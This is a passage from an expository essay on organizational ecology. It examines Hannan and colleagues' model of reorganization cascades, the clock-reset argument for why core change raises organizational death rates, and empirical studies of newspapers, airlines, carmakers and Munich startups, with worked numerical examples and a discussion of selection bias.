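In the flat structure, each of the two lower units has an even chance of a violation, so head office causes one violation on average, which takes 4 months to repair. In the chain, finance also has an even chance, but sales is affected only if finance is affected and then disturbs it, which has a probability of 0.25. The cross-linked structure contains all of these routes, so sales can suffer two violations, one from head office and one from finance. The model adds their repair times even if the repairs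 overlap.

Hannan and colleagues write that the top unit of the flat structure is less central than the top unit of the chain, but their formula gives the opposite result. The flat structure's top unit scores $2p$ and the chain's scores $p + p^2$. The first score is larger for every probability $p$ between 0 and 1, and the two are equal at 1. The slip does not affect the theorems, which depend on the formula.

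The ranking in the paper's prose makes more sense as a claim about elapsed time. If violations are certain and each repair takes exactly four months, both structures need eight months of reorganizing in total, but in the flat structure finance and sales can work in parallel and finish in four months, while the chain takes all eight. If the probability of a violation is 0.5 and the two violations in the flat structure are independent, the expected elapsed time is three months in both structures. The paper discusses both total and elapsed time but builds its theorems on total time, partly because it seems a reasonable guide to disruption and partly because it simplifies the derivation.

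Comparing whole organizations also requires a measure that does not depend on where a change begins. The model uses the mean centrality of all the units, which Hannan and colleagues call intricacy, $I$. By Theorem 2, if every unit is equally likely to start a change, the expected total reorganizing time is the product of viscosity and intricacy, $\tau I$. The flat structure has the lowest intricacy, as the prose suggests it should, because two of its three units can change without affecting the others.

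Because the factors are multiplied, faster repairs can make up for greater entanglement. If the cross-linked firm repaired violations in 2 months instead of 4, a change starting in a random unit would take it about 1.2 months, slightly less than the slower flat firm's 1.3.

When $p$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 4 months, each extra unit directly under head office adds 2 months to the reorganizing time caused by a change at the top. Each extra link at the bottom of a chain adds half as much as the one before, so the total stays below 4 months however long the chain. A change at the top therefore causes more reorganizing time in a very wide flat structure than in a very long chain. If changes can start anywhere, the chain has the higher average, which approaches 4 months, compared with 2 in the flat structure.

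Reorganizing can take much longer when constraints form a loop. The definition of constraint includes the flow of work, so units that pass work back and forth may constrain each other. If three units each constrain the other two and the probability of a violation is 0.4, the expected number of violations is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4, or 16 months of reorganizing. At 0.5 every term is 1 and the sum grows without limit, so a small increase in coupling can turn a manageable change into one with no limit on its expected length. This is an extreme version of the 1984 worry about adjustments that come back to their source.

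### From reorganizing time to the risk of death

Theorem 6 compares two organizations in the same population that have equal resources and each undergo one cascade. The one with the larger product of intricacy and viscosity should have the larger increase in its death rate. The derivation assumes that a unit is more likely to miss an opportunity while it is reorganizing, that missed opportunities slow the growth of an organization's resources, and that organizations with fewer resources die at higher rates. The 1984 theorem about complexity follows from these premises, and so does Assumption 9, which Hannan and Freeman had assumed without proof. Like the other theorems, Theorem 6 is a presumption that allows exceptions.

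Theorem 6 is reliable only for comparing organizations with the same number of units. The model divides an organization's opportunities equally among its units, so that a firm cannot attract more opportunities just by splitting itself up. One unit out of thirty therefore handles far fewer opportunities than one out of three, and less is lost when it is distracted. With a probability of 0.5 and a viscosity of 4 months, as before, a chain of thirty units has an intricacy of about 0.93 and spends about 3.7 months reorganizing after a typical change, against 2.3 for the cross-linked firm above. The theorem therefore ranks the chain as riskier. But the model's own assumptions imply the reverse, because the chain loses only as much attention as if the whole firm had been distracted for about 4 days, compared with about 23 days for the cross-linked firm.

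General Motors is an awkward case for the theory because the company survived its cascade and went on to dominate the industry. Hannan and colleagues answered with another passage from Sloan, who credited the company's position partly to mistakes by its competitors, including Ford, and partly to its reversal of some of its own. They inferred that the costs of adjustment were significant and would have damaged General Motors severely if its rivals had not been in similar trouble. They thought the car market was expanding so fast that all the main producers were probably suffering from reorganization.

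Sloan's remark is weak evidence for this because he mentions mistakes, not reorganizations. Ford kept making the Model T until 1927, so its trouble may have come from changing too little. The new structure may also have been better, and worth the disruption. The model does not assume that the initial change is good or bad, and it includes no benefits that could offset the harm a cascade does. One surviving firm cannot refute a claim about death rates, and the example is more useful as an illustration of a cascade than as evidence that cascades kill firms.

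### What the model assumes

Hannan and colleagues called their simplifications "ad-hoc assumptions" and expected later work to relax them. They assumed that within an organization, every linked pair of units has the same probability of an induced violation, every violation takes the same expected time to repair, and every unit is equally likely to start a change. They also assumed that opportunities arrive at a constant rate, which is the same for organizations with equal resources, and that all units in a population are equally likely to miss them.

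Hannan and colleagues assumed that every unit is equally likely to start a change. They granted that it might be more natural to expect units near the top to start more changes, and said that their theorems would still hold in modified form. But dropping the assumption can change which structure is best. When each of the three units starts a third of the changes, the flat structure spends less time reorganizing than the chain. If head office starts more than half of them, with the rest split evenly, the flat structure spends more. Since reorganizations in real firms often come from the top, a flat hierarchy may protect a firm less than its low intricacy suggests.

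The scores also depend on how the researcher divides the organization into units. If sales counts as one department, head office in the flat structure has a centrality of 1. If sales counts as five regional offices, each directly under head office, the centrality rises to 3 and the expected reorganizing time rises from 4 months to 12, though the firm is the same. Comparisons of intricacy between firms mean little unless the researcher divides each firm at the same level of detail.

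The model also leaves out most of the processes that delay or prevent change. Hannan and colleagues listed four kinds: structural ones such as intricacy and viscosity, the moral value that members attach to existing arrangements, interest-group politics, and learning from feedback over time. The 2003 paper models only some of the structural ones. In the university example, it can represent how many departments a new curriculum would disturb, but not the classics professor's determination to stop it.

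### Has anyone measured a cascade?

The 2003 paper does not estimate any of its quantities from data. Studies of change and mortality typically track one kind of change through a whole population, such as a change in basic product design among bicycle makers, and compare death rates before and after. Such studies cannot show whether the change started a cascade or came in the middle of one, how long the firm spent reorganizing, or when it finished.

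Hannan and colleagues used this blind spot to explain an apparent conflict between their model and the evidence. The model implies that the death rate keeps rising throughout a cascade, while studies usually find that it jumps when the change happens and then falls. They suggested that the fall might come solely from how the studies were designed. That could be right, since studies usually count time from a recorded change and keep counting after the reorganization has ended. But the argument also explains away evidence that appears to contradict the model, and only data on whole cascades could show whether the explanation is correct.

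Parker and van Witteloostuijn later modeled such cascades mathematically in *Reorganizational Proliferation*. In their model, managers reorganize to correct a poor fit with the environment, without anticipating that this will prompt further reorganizations. A reorganization prompts others if it is neither too small to matter nor so drastic that it exhausts the firm's capacity for more. Depending on how hard managers try to reorganize and how strongly the organization resists, the result ranges from complete stasis to chaos, and some firms never stop reorganizing.

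A made-up rule of the same form shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the amount of reorganization this year, from 0 to 1, and suppose next year's amount is $a\,x(1-x)$, where $a$ measures how strongly one reorganization prompts the next. If $a$ is 0.8, reorganization dies out. If it is 2.5, the yearly amount settles at 0.6. At 3.2 it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80, and at 4 it almost never settles into any pattern. Parker and van Witteloostuijn point out that managers in some such cases could not work out the rule even from a full record of their firm's past.

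Measuring the 2003 model's quantities in a single firm seems feasible. A researcher would need a map of which units constrain which others, and a log of structural changes and the adjustments that followed. If 40 changes each touched 5 subordinate units and 60 of those 200 units had to reorganize, the induction probability would be about 0.3, and the average time those 60 took would give the viscosity. No study of a whole organizational population appears to have done this. Trade directories and company registers, the usual sources for such studies, record foundings, closures and sometimes a change of product, but not how long a department took to adjust. A study of death rates would need that information for both failed and surviving firms.

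## Why reorganizing raises the risk of failure

Cascades matter for survival because, under Assumption 9 of the 1984 article, an organization's death rate rises the longer it spends reorganizing. Hannan and Freeman also thought reorganizing was dangerous because attempting a change makes an organization less reliable and completing it makes the organization resemble a new one in some respects.

### Reorganizing as a state

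In the 1984 model, an organization starts with its original structure and may later begin to reorganize. It can then complete the new structure, go back to the old one, or die. Someone who looks only at completed changes will miss the organizations that died or went back.

Suppose reorganizing firms complete the change at a rate of 0.5 a year, give up at 0.3 and die at 0.2. Half of them then end up with a new structure, 30 percent return to the old one and 20 percent die. If the completion rate drops to 0.2 and the other rates stay the same, 29 percent die, because firms spend longer in the dangerous period of reorganization.

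Hannan and Freeman assumed that attempting to reorganize lowers reliability (Assumption 6), since an organization can't work in its usual way while it is dismantling one structure and building another. Selection favors reliable organizations, so attempts at reorganization raise death rates (Theorem 4). This applies even when the plan is good and the attempt succeeds.

To model the danger growing with time, they used a formula named after Benjamin Gompertz, a nineteenth-century actuary who studied human mortality:

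$$\mu(s) = h\,e^{gs}$$

Here $s$ is the time since the reorganization began, $h$ is the death rate at the start and $g$ is how fast it grows. If $h$ is 0.06 and $g$ is 0.5 a year, the death rate is about 0.10 after one year and 0.16 after two. About 7 percent of firms die during a one-year reorganization and 34 percent die during a three-year one. At a constant rate of 0.06, only 16 percent would die in three years.

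### Why a reorganized firm resembles a new one

The second danger comes from Stinchcombe's liability of newness, the higher death rate of young organizations. In a new organization, strangers have to learn to trust one another. They have no settled ways of handling ordinary problems and no agreed penalties for people who take advantage of others. Outsiders don't yet know whether they can rely on the organization.

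Hannan and Freeman built this into their theory with two assumptions and two theorems:

- **Assumption 4.** Reproducibility of structure increases with age.
- **Theorem 2.** Structural inertia therefore increases with age.
- **Theorem 3.** Death rates therefore decrease with age.
- **Assumption 8.** Structural reorganization produces a liability of newness.

Theorem 2 follows because reproducible structures resist change. The argument for Theorem 3 has the same gap as the argument for the original inertia theorem, because a more reproducible organization is not necessarily more reliable.

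According to Assumption 8, the clock-reset argument, a firm that changes its core has to work out new roles and routines, and its customers and lenders have to get used to it again. Its death rate should therefore rise back to roughly that of a new firm, then fall again as the new structure settles.

A formula named after another actuary, William Makeham, describes the decline:

$$\mu(t) = a + b\,e^{-ct}$$

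The constant $a$ is the death rate that an organization approaches as it ages, $b$ is the extra risk at founding, and $c$ is how quickly that risk fades. After a reorganization, $t$ starts again from zero.

Suppose $a$ is 0.05, $b$ is 0.15 and $c$ is 0.3 a year. A new firm's death rate is then 0.20, and a ten-year-old firm's is about 0.057. If the ten-year-old firm reorganizes and its clock goes back to zero, its death rate returns to 0.20. The new structure might also suit the market better, which would lower $a$ from then on. The table follows 1,000 ten-year-old firms under three scenarios, leaving out any deaths during the reorganization.

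| Years later | Alive if they keep the old structure | Alive if they reorganize and $a$ stays at 0.05 | Alive if they reorganize and $a$ falls to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 836 | 861 |
| 5 | 764 | 528 | 614 |
| 10 | 592 | 377 | 509 |
| 16 | 438 | 274 | 442 |
| 30 | 218 | 135 | 333 |

In the last column, the death rate of the reorganized firms falls below that of the unchanged ones after a little over five years. But by then many more reorganized firms have died, and it takes about 16 years for their number of survivors to catch up.

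The further a firm's risk of failure has fallen, the more harm a reset does. In this example, a reset that brings no gain eventually leaves a group of ten-year-old firms with 38 percent fewer survivors than it would have had otherwise. For two-year-old firms the loss is 20 percent, because they were still fairly likely to fail before they changed.

### Process effects and content effects

Later researchers distinguished the process effect of a change, which is the harm done by going through it, from the content effect, which is the gain or loss from being in the new state afterwards. In the table, comparing the first two scenarios gives the process effect, and comparing the last two gives the content effect.

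Theorem 4 concerns only the process effect, so an organization may still gain by reorganizing if the content effect is large enough and lasts long enough. If the new structure lowers $a$ by 0.01 instead of 0.03, the firms in the example take more than 47 years to break even, and few managers would wait that long.

The content effect also depends on what would have happened without the change. Suppose the market changes so that the old structure's $a$ rises to 0.15, while the new structure's $a$ stays at 0.05. Firms that reorganize then break even after about two and a half years. A reorganization that would be a mistake in a stable market can therefore be necessary in a changing one.

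Larsen and Lomi explain in *Resetting the Clock* (2018, a reprint of a 1999 article) why the two effects are difficult to estimate separately. The theory predicts that the process effect raises death rates, but the content effect can raise or lower them, and comparing changed with unchanged firms measures only the sum of the two. In the example, reorganizing would look harmful after five years of follow-up but helpful after thirty.

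If the theory is right, the process effect should fade with time while the content effect lasts. Researchers can try to separate the two by tracking the death rate in the years after a change, as some of the population studies have done. The separation is only approximate, because a new structure can lose its advantage when competitors copy it.

### Do organizations become safer as they age?

The clock-reset argument depends on organizations becoming safer as they age, and the evidence for this is mixed. Daepp and colleagues found that the death rate of listed North American companies is roughly constant with age. In other populations, researchers found that the death rate rises during the first months and falls only later. They called this a liability of adolescence and explained it by a honeymoon period in which new organizations live off their initial resources.

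Yang and Aldrich (2017) argued in *“The liability of newness” revisited* that the usual data could not settle this dispute. Most researchers had used registers of established firms, which leave out ventures that died before being registered. Yang and Aldrich instead used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people trying to start a business, then interviewed those people repeatedly. They confirmed the liability of newness and found a much higher early risk of failure than previous studies had.

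They also found that only a few starting conditions lowered the risk of failure. Founders' later actions mattered much more, including raising more money, establishing routines and getting outsiders to recognize the business as a separate entity. This held after controlling for financial performance. It supports Hannan and Freeman's view that organizations become safer by building a structure, although the pattern may also exist because founders put more work into ventures they privately expect to succeed.

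But unlike someone trying to start a business, a firm that reorganizes already has a legal form, a bank account and customers, so its clock may go back only part of the way. If the ten-year-old firm above went back to the position of a three-year-old firm, its death rate would rise to 0.11 instead of 0.20. If reserves protect new organizations for a while, they should protect reorganizing ones too, so the extra deaths might come only when the money runs out.

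A more serious problem is that death rates can fall with age even if no organization becomes safer. Suppose half of all new firms have a constant death rate of 0.20 and the other half a constant rate of 0.05. The average rate falls from 0.125 at founding to about 0.077 after ten years, because most of the weak firms have died. Reorganizing would not reset this decline, because it doesn't bring the weak firms back or turn strong firms into weak ones. The clock-reset argument therefore requires at least some of the decline to come from what organizations build up over time.

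Death rates may also rise again at older ages. In *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos dropped their earlier assumption that performance keeps improving with age, because it contradicted the best evidence. In their model, an organization's appeal to its customers is the appeal of its product multiplied by a fraction that depends on how well the organization serves them. As organizations age, they get better at serving customers but find it harder to keep up with changing tastes. Suppose a restaurant's service improves, raising the fraction from 0.5 to 0.9, while the appeal of its menu falls from 100 to 50. Its total appeal falls from 50 to 45. If an organization's appeal becomes too low relative to its competitors' to cover its costs, it uses up its resources and its death rate rises.

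This can happen even if competition does not get stronger. Le Mens and colleagues estimated a version of the model on American microbreweries and brewpubs and found obsolescence among the brewpubs.

*Paradise Lost?* (2009), a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, separated the age of an organization from the age of its design. It found strong support for two opposing effects of an organization's own age, maturation and senescence, and weaker evidence that communes suffered because their designs had become obsolete.

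If both effects operate, resetting the clock destroys the benefits of maturity but may also remove some of the problems of old age. A reorganization could then be most harmful to a firm in its prime and might even lower the death rate of a very old one. Hannan and Freeman's formula can't represent this, because in it a firm's death rate never rises with age and a reset can only raise it unless the new structure lowers $a$.

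### Do organizations change more slowly as they age?

Theorem 2, which predicts that inertia increases with age, is a separate claim from Theorem 3. The sociologists Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart (2000) studied it using patents held by semiconductor and biotechnology firms. They found that firms patented more as they got older, which seems to contradict the theorem. But the older firms' patents had less impact on later inventions, cited older technology and stayed closer to the firm's own previous work.

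These results don't show whether older firms change faster or slower overall. In a 2015 paper on the speed of change, Hannan and colleagues reanalyzed the biotechnology data to get a single measure of change. They described each patent by which of 2,458 technical subclasses it cited, then calculated how far each firm's collection of patents moved each year. Their data covered 61 firms between 1987 and 1994.

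The speed fell with age. In comparisons of each firm with itself over time, the estimated speed started at about 8.5 and fell by about 1.1 a year at first. In comparisons of firms within the same year, it started at about 3.9 and fell by about 0.4 a year. In both cases the decline slowed and stopped at around age 20, but almost none of the observations were of firms older than that.

Comparing a firm only with itself can't separate aging from other trends in the industry, because the firm gets one year older every calendar year. The second comparison avoids this problem but doesn't account for lasting differences between firms.

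The measure is also biased toward finding a slowdown, because it averages over all of a firm's patents, old and new, and counts the old ones as having moved zero. Suppose a firm with 8 patents adds 2 new ones, each at a distance of 6 from its nearest existing patent. Its speed is 12 divided by 10, or 1.2. If a firm with 38 patents adds the same two, its speed is 12 divided by 40, or 0.3, although its new research is just as different from its earlier work. Hannan and colleagues controlled for the number of patents a firm held and report that the result holds for other ways of computing speed, so the bias may not explain all of the decline.

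The reanalysis was meant mainly as a proof of concept, and it measures what firms patent, not how they are organized. It moderately supports the idea that firms become more inert with age, but it doesn't show that they become less likely to fail.

### Repeated resets

If inertia increases with age, resetting an organization's clock should also make it easier to change again. One reason, in Hannan and colleagues' model of cultural resistance, is that resistance builds up as members live with an arrangement, so changing the arrangement removes it. They suggest replacing calendar age with an internal clock that tracks how much experience members have with the current structure. Changing one feature out of many would set this clock back only a little.

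Larsen and Lomi simulated what happens when an organization's clock can reset repeatedly. In their model, pressure for change builds when reliability falls short of expectations, and the organization attempts a change once the pressure passes a threshold. This threshold rises with inertia. Each attempt reduces inertia and experience by a partly random amount. In one run of 100 periods, the organization went through major changes around periods 40, 60 and 80, and its reliability fell and recovered in rough cycles.

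Larsen and Lomi then varied how far back managers looked when judging performance. Managers who looked mainly at the most recent results were quicker to attempt changes, which kept inertia low and made further changes more likely. Their organization had about half as much accumulated experience as in the baseline run, and at times it had none. These results depend on relationships that Larsen and Lomi chose for the model, so they show what the theory can imply, not how often real firms enter this cycle.

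The Makeham example gives a rough sense of how much repeated reorganization would reduce survival. Of 1,000 new firms that never reorganize, 223 survive twenty years. If reorganizing returns their risk of failure to that of a new firm every five years, without any lasting gain, only 78 survive.

### Why the effect of size is indeterminate

Hannan and Freeman made two assumptions about size:

- **Assumption 5.** Inertia increases with size within each class of organization.
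- **Assumption 7.** Death rates decrease with size.

A small firm run by its owner can change almost as soon as the owner decides to, while a large one has to change what many people do. But a large firm has more resources to get through a bad period.

These assumptions do not determine whether large or small organizations change more often. Suppose 20 of every 100 small firms begin to reorganize in a year, and 8 of them complete the change, 8 die and 4 go back to the old structure. Of every 100 large firms, 10 begin, of which 7 complete the change, 1 dies and 2 go back. Slightly more of the small firms have changed. If instead 6 of the 20 small firms complete the change and 10 die, slightly more of the large firms have changed. Both sets of numbers fit the assumptions.

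In the first case, a researcher who counted only completed changes would find that size made little difference, and would miss that small firms were eight times as likely to die while attempting to change.

It isn't clear that large organizations are safer once they start to reorganize. They have more resources, but they may also have more units to adjust and so stay at risk for longer. The effects of size are also hard to separate from those of age, because organizations tend to grow as they get older. If small organizations die more often, the old ones that remain will be mostly large, and their size, rather than their age, may make them safer or harder to change. But according to Yang and Aldrich, many of the early studies that supported the liability of newness controlled for size and still found that death rates fell with age.

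## Studies of whether change raises failure rates

Researchers began testing the theory's claims about change in the mid-1980s, mostly with event-history models. They looked at whether the death rate of organizations jumped after a core change and then declined, and whether peripheral changes had little effect.

The results that best fit the theory come from a 1993 study by Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A newspaper's death rate rose immediately after a change and then declined, as it would if the change had made the newspaper new again. A change also made another change of the same type more likely, and this effect faded too. Both effects depended partly on the newspaper's stage of life.

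Studies of other populations have had less consistent results. *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) lists the Finnish study and two others, one on bicycle makers and one on organizations of women and racial minorities, as finding short-term harm. It also lists three studies that found the opposite, two on the wine industry and one on American carmakers.

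### Airlines

Kelly and Amburgey, who co-wrote the Finnish study two years later, found no link between change and survival among American airlines. Their *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (1991) followed 136 airlines from June 1962 to June 1985, during which 62 failed. They counted an airline as failed if it closed or another company absorbed it, and leaving out the absorbed airlines did not affect the results.

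Airlines seemed a good place to look for inertia because passengers and regulators expect them to be reliable. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle, and in 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for a single passenger. The industry's environment also changed suddenly in October 1978, when Congress deregulated airlines and ended forty years of federal control over entry, exit and prices.

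Kelly and Amburgey counted four changes of strategy as core changes. An airline could broaden the range of what it carried (passengers, mail, parcels or heavy freight), narrow that range, diversify by buying other businesses, or sell such businesses off. They counted mergers with similar airlines as peripheral changes. None of the five had a statistically significant effect on the death rate. Of all the factors they considered, only size did, with larger airlines failing less often.

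However, the study was too small to rule out a large effect. The airlines made 89 core changes, only ten of them sell-offs. If the estimates are ordinary coefficients of the log-linear model that Kelly and Amburgey describe, each sell-off about doubled the death rate, but anything from a 30 percent reduction to a sixfold increase would fit the data. For an airline that broadened what it carried, the range is 0.6 to 2.6 times the usual rate.

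They also assumed that the harm from change accumulates, so they counted an airline's changes to date and ignored when it made them. An airline that had changed once, in 1965, therefore got the same score in 1985 as one whose only change came the month before. If the harm fades, as it did among the Finnish newspapers, this method would understate the harm soon after a change.

Kelly and Amburgey also expected airlines to change strategy more often after deregulation. In their basic model, airlines made three of the four kinds of change less often, which they took as evidence against inertia theory. The result could as easily support the theory, since inertia is relative to the environment, and airlines that changed strategy less just after deregulation look inert.

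In a study of 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto between 1970 and 1982, core changes became more common during two periods of new legislation. In a study of 756 Toronto day care centers between 1971 and 1989, core changes became less common when it cost small businesses more to borrow. The two results need not conflict, because new legislation can give an organization a reason to change, while expensive credit makes change harder to pay for.

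### Carmakers

Dobrev, Kim and Carroll had far more data for *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, which covers American carmakers from 1885 to 1981. The historical catalogs they used list 2,197 firms, many of them small and short-lived. They counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, moved to another industry or disappeared from the sources without explanation, and they treated merged firms as censored.

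They measured change by whether the midpoint of the range of engine power across a firm's models moved from one year to the next. They treated a move as a change in market position, and therefore in the firm's core.

On its own, a move had no significant effect on the death rate. An effect appeared only when Dobrev and colleagues let it vary with the firm's size. For a firm that makes $s$ cars a year and has a very narrow range of engines, their estimates imply that a move multiplies the death rate by

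$$m(s) = e^{-0.33 + 0.22 \ln s - 0.014 (\ln s)^2}$$

A move multiplied the death rate by 0.72 for a firm that made one car a year, 1.37 for 50 cars, 1.71 for 2,600 (the peak) and 1.04 for a million. It therefore raised the death rate of firms making between about six and a million cars a year, and lowered it for firms outside that range. Dobrev and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that larger firms have more units to adjust but that the very largest have enough resources to get through the disruption.

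Firms with a broad range of engines suffered less from change. Each extra horsepower of range lowered the multiplier on the failure rate by about 0.8 percent, so a range of 67 horsepower offset the harm even at its peak. Dobrev and colleagues suggest that such firms already have practice in moving resources between products.

These moves are probably not what Hannan and Freeman meant by core change. Firms moved in 4,653 of the 8,892 yearly records, or just over half, whereas under their theory core changes should be rare. About two thirds of the records belong to firms that made 50 cars or fewer that year. The measure gives the same score to a workshop that fits a bigger engine to its twenty-first car and to an established manufacturer that moves to a different part of the market. The workshop has hardly reorganized, but the manufacturer may have to retool its factories and find new dealers.

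Beck and colleagues listed three studies that found the opposite of short-term harm. One of them, a study of technical innovation by Carroll and Teo, covered almost the same firms over the same years as the later paper, which Carroll co-authored. So even within one industry, the result can depend on which change researchers record and how they model it.

### Which changes count as core

Singh, House and Tucker were the first to test the link between core change and failure, in a 1986 study of voluntary organizations. According to Kelly and Amburgey, changes in an organization's service area and sponsor were associated with a higher death rate, but changes in its goals and structure were not. Replacing the chief executive, which Singh and his colleagues treated as a peripheral change, was associated with a lower death rate.

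These results contradict the ranking in the 1984 theory, which puts goals first among the core features. A charity can rewrite its mission statement without changing its daily work, but losing a sponsor may cost it most of its income. The results fit the theory's list of core features less well than they fit the idea that core features are those through which an organization obtains resources.

Haveman found similarly mixed results in a 1990 study of California savings and loan associations, which mostly lent money for homes. Three kinds of core change raised the death rate and five had no detectable effect. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the three, since the chance of three or more false alarms in eight independent tests is under 1 percent at the usual significance threshold. But the result is much weaker than a theory about core change in general would predict.

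The table sorts the main results by how the researchers classified each change.

| Change | Researchers | Classified as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service area, sponsor | Singh, House and Tucker | Core | Higher death rate |
| Goals, structure | Singh, House and Tucker | Core | No link with death rate |
| Goods carried, diversification | Kelly and Amburgey | Core | No significant effect on death rate |
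| Midpoint of engine range | Dobrev and colleagues | Core | Higher death rate, except for the smallest and largest firms |
| Chief executive | Beck and colleagues | Core | Slower growth in employment |
| Chief executive | Singh, House and Tucker | Peripheral | Lower death rate |
| Mergers with similar airlines | Kelly and Amburgey | Peripheral | No significant effect on death rate |
| Location, premises, equity, legal form | Beck and colleagues | Peripheral | No significant effect on growth |

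None of the peripheral changes in the table did detectable harm, as the theory predicts. But researchers have some discretion over which changes they call peripheral. Singh, House and Tucker classified replacing a chief executive as peripheral, while Beck and colleagues classified it as core. If the two teams had used each other's labels, the table would contain a peripheral change that did harm and a core change that helped.

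Dobrev and colleagues noticed the same inconsistency. In an earlier study of newspapers, Dobrev had counted the replacement of an editor-in-chief as a core change. They concluded that a feature can be core in one organization and peripheral in another, even within the same population. The owner of a business with two employees makes up most of its authority structure, while a large charity may replace a salaried director without changing anything else. Hannan and colleagues proposed defining core change by the further changes it sets off, which would solve this in principle, but Dobrev and colleagues did not observe those further changes either and used firm size as a stand-in for their number.

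### Process and content effects in practice

Among the Finnish newspapers, the harm faded over time, as expected of a process effect. Dobrev and colleagues mention two other studies, including the one of women's and minority organizations, in which researchers found no sign that the danger subsided. They suggest that part of the harm in such cases may be a content effect, caused by having moved to the wrong place.

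Their own data on carmakers cannot settle whether any harm from a move fades with time. The number of years since a firm's last move had no significant effect on its death rate, but firms moved so often that the average gap was only 0.17 years. Few firms stayed put long enough for any harm to fade.

Content effects should matter most just after the environment has changed greatly. Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001), in *Organizational Environments in Flux*, studied two California industries after the regulatory changes of the early 1980s. Hospitals lost a review process that had kept competitors out, and the federal government began paying them a fixed rate for each diagnosis instead of reimbursing their costs. Savings and loan associations could now put up to 45 percent of their assets into consumer loans and up to 40 percent into mortgages on nonresidential property.

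Haveman and colleagues argued that upheavals like these reduce the rewards for inertia, making organizations more likely to gain from change. They found that the new rules prompted both kinds of organization to shift their areas of business and replace their chief executives. Both responses affected later financial performance, and the effect depended on timing, especially for executive replacement.

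Financial performance differs from survival. A hospital can lose money for years while donors or a parent organization keep it open, and a profitable savings association can disappear in a merger. The study is therefore evidence about whether change helps or hurts an organization, but only indirect evidence about selection.

If standing still is also dangerous, a study could find no effect of change on failure rates in an industry where change was both very disruptive and very necessary. Schwarz, Yang and colleagues (2018) started from the premise that inert firms are more likely to fail when their environment changes because they cannot keep up. They argued that researchers had treated inertia as uniform, and they classified its forms and compared the failure risk associated with each in 755 firms from 52 industries on the Taiwanese stock exchange.

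Kim, in *Post-Entry On-going Organizational Changes in Core Activities of Foreign Subsidiaries*, reports a result that contradicts the theory, though with qualifications. Among 2,582 foreign investments by Korean textile firms, subsidiaries that kept changing their core activities (the amount invested, the ownership and the product) after entering a country had a lower death rate. But a parent company is more likely to put money into a subsidiary that is already doing well, so the investment may be a result of good prospects rather than their cause.

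### Why failing and thriving firms both mislead

This problem affects nearly every study in the field, because organizations do not change at random, and some change because they are in trouble. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are in trouble and die at a rate of 30 percent a year, while the other 900 die at 5 percent. Half the troubled firms and a tenth of the healthy ones reorganize, and reorganizing has no effect. In the first year, about 14 percent of the reorganized firms die, against 6.5 percent of the rest. Anyone who could not see which firms were in trouble would conclude that reorganizing had more than doubled the death rate.

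The apparent harm also fades. The troubled firms die off quickly, so by the sixth year the death rates are 7.7 percent for the reorganized firms and 5.3 percent for the others. But death rates would also jump and then decline if reorganizing made firms as vulnerable as new ones, so death rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The bias runs the other way when success prompts the change, as when a firm moves to larger premises because it is growing. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical firms, one growing 10 percent a year and the other 2 percent. The faster one expands its product line in the sixth year of ten, and its growth drops to 6 percent that year before recovering. A researcher who pools the two firms finds average growth of 9.2 percent after the change and 4.7 percent without it, and concludes that the change helped. But the faster firm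 grew slightly more slowly after the change than before it.

Beck and colleagues recommend making this second comparison for every firm, using a fixed-effects model. The model gives each firm its own constant, which accounts for any lasting difference between firms, whether or not the researcher has measured it.

One study covered about 1,370 businesses founded in and around Munich in 1985 and 1986, nearly all of which started with fewer than ten employees. The founders reported how many people they employed each year and when they had made any of five changes. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on annual growth in employment. A value of 0.10 means growth was about 10 percentage points higher.

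| Change | Ordinary regression | Fixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger premises | 0.102* | −0.019 |
| More equity | 0.083* | −0.010 |
| New legal form | 0.056* | 0.000 |
| New location | 0.051* | −0.024 |
| New chief executive | −0.002 | −0.107* |

(An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.)

Four changes appear to help growth in the ordinary regression, while a new chief executive appears to make no difference. When the model includes fixed effects, the four benefits disappear and a new chief executive harms growth. Beck and colleagues had classified the four changes as peripheral and a new chief executive as a core change, so the corrected results match the 1984 theory.

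This is some of the better evidence for the distinction between core and peripheral change, but it concerns growth rather than death. Most of the businesses were tiny, and 82 percent of the yearly growth rates were exactly zero. The analysis also left out businesses that died soon after founding, because it required at least three yearly employment figures for each one.

Fixed effects also remove only lasting differences between firms. Suppose a firm normally grows 5 percent a year, grows 15 percent in one lucky year, moves to bigger premises, and then returns to 5 percent. Its average growth over the four years before the move is 7.5 percent, so the move appears to have cut its growth by 2.5 points a year. The same error makes a change after one unlucky year look beneficial. Among the Munich firms, low performance tended to lead to a new chief executive, so this bias probably made the replacements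 look less harmful than they were. But if the poor performance was the start of a lasting decline, the replacement appears responsible for a fall that would have happened anyway.

A more basic problem is that this method can't be used on survival. Researchers can compare a firm's growth before and after a change because it has a growth rate every year, but a firm dies only once, so they can't compare its death rate with its own past. When researchers applied ordinary survival models to the Munich founders, all five changes, including the new chief executive, appeared to lower the death rate. Beck and colleagues thought these results were very probably biased, but had no correction as simple as the one for growth. Other methods depend on assumptions about unmeasured differences between firms, and no data can check those assumptions.

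Another approach is to model why firms change. Greve, who studied core change and performance in 1999, estimated each organization's likelihood of changing and then included it in his model of performance. Beck and colleagues thought this promising when performance levels shift over time and researchers have enough information to predict which organizations will change.

Dobrev and colleagues ran a check like this on their carmakers by adding a term to the failure model that corrected for which firms were likely to move. The term was not significant. The harm from a move still rose with size at about the same rate, though the evidence that it fell again among the very largest firms became weaker. The check can only correct for what the researchers could measure, so the results could still be biased if managers moved because of something the catalogs do not record, such as an unpaid loan.

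### Does change lead to more change?

The Finnish study found that a change made further changes of the same type more likely, a pattern researchers call repetitive momentum. The usual explanation is that members become skilled and confident at a kind of change they have made before. If momentum is real, it could lead organizations into the repeated resets that Larsen and Lomi simulated.

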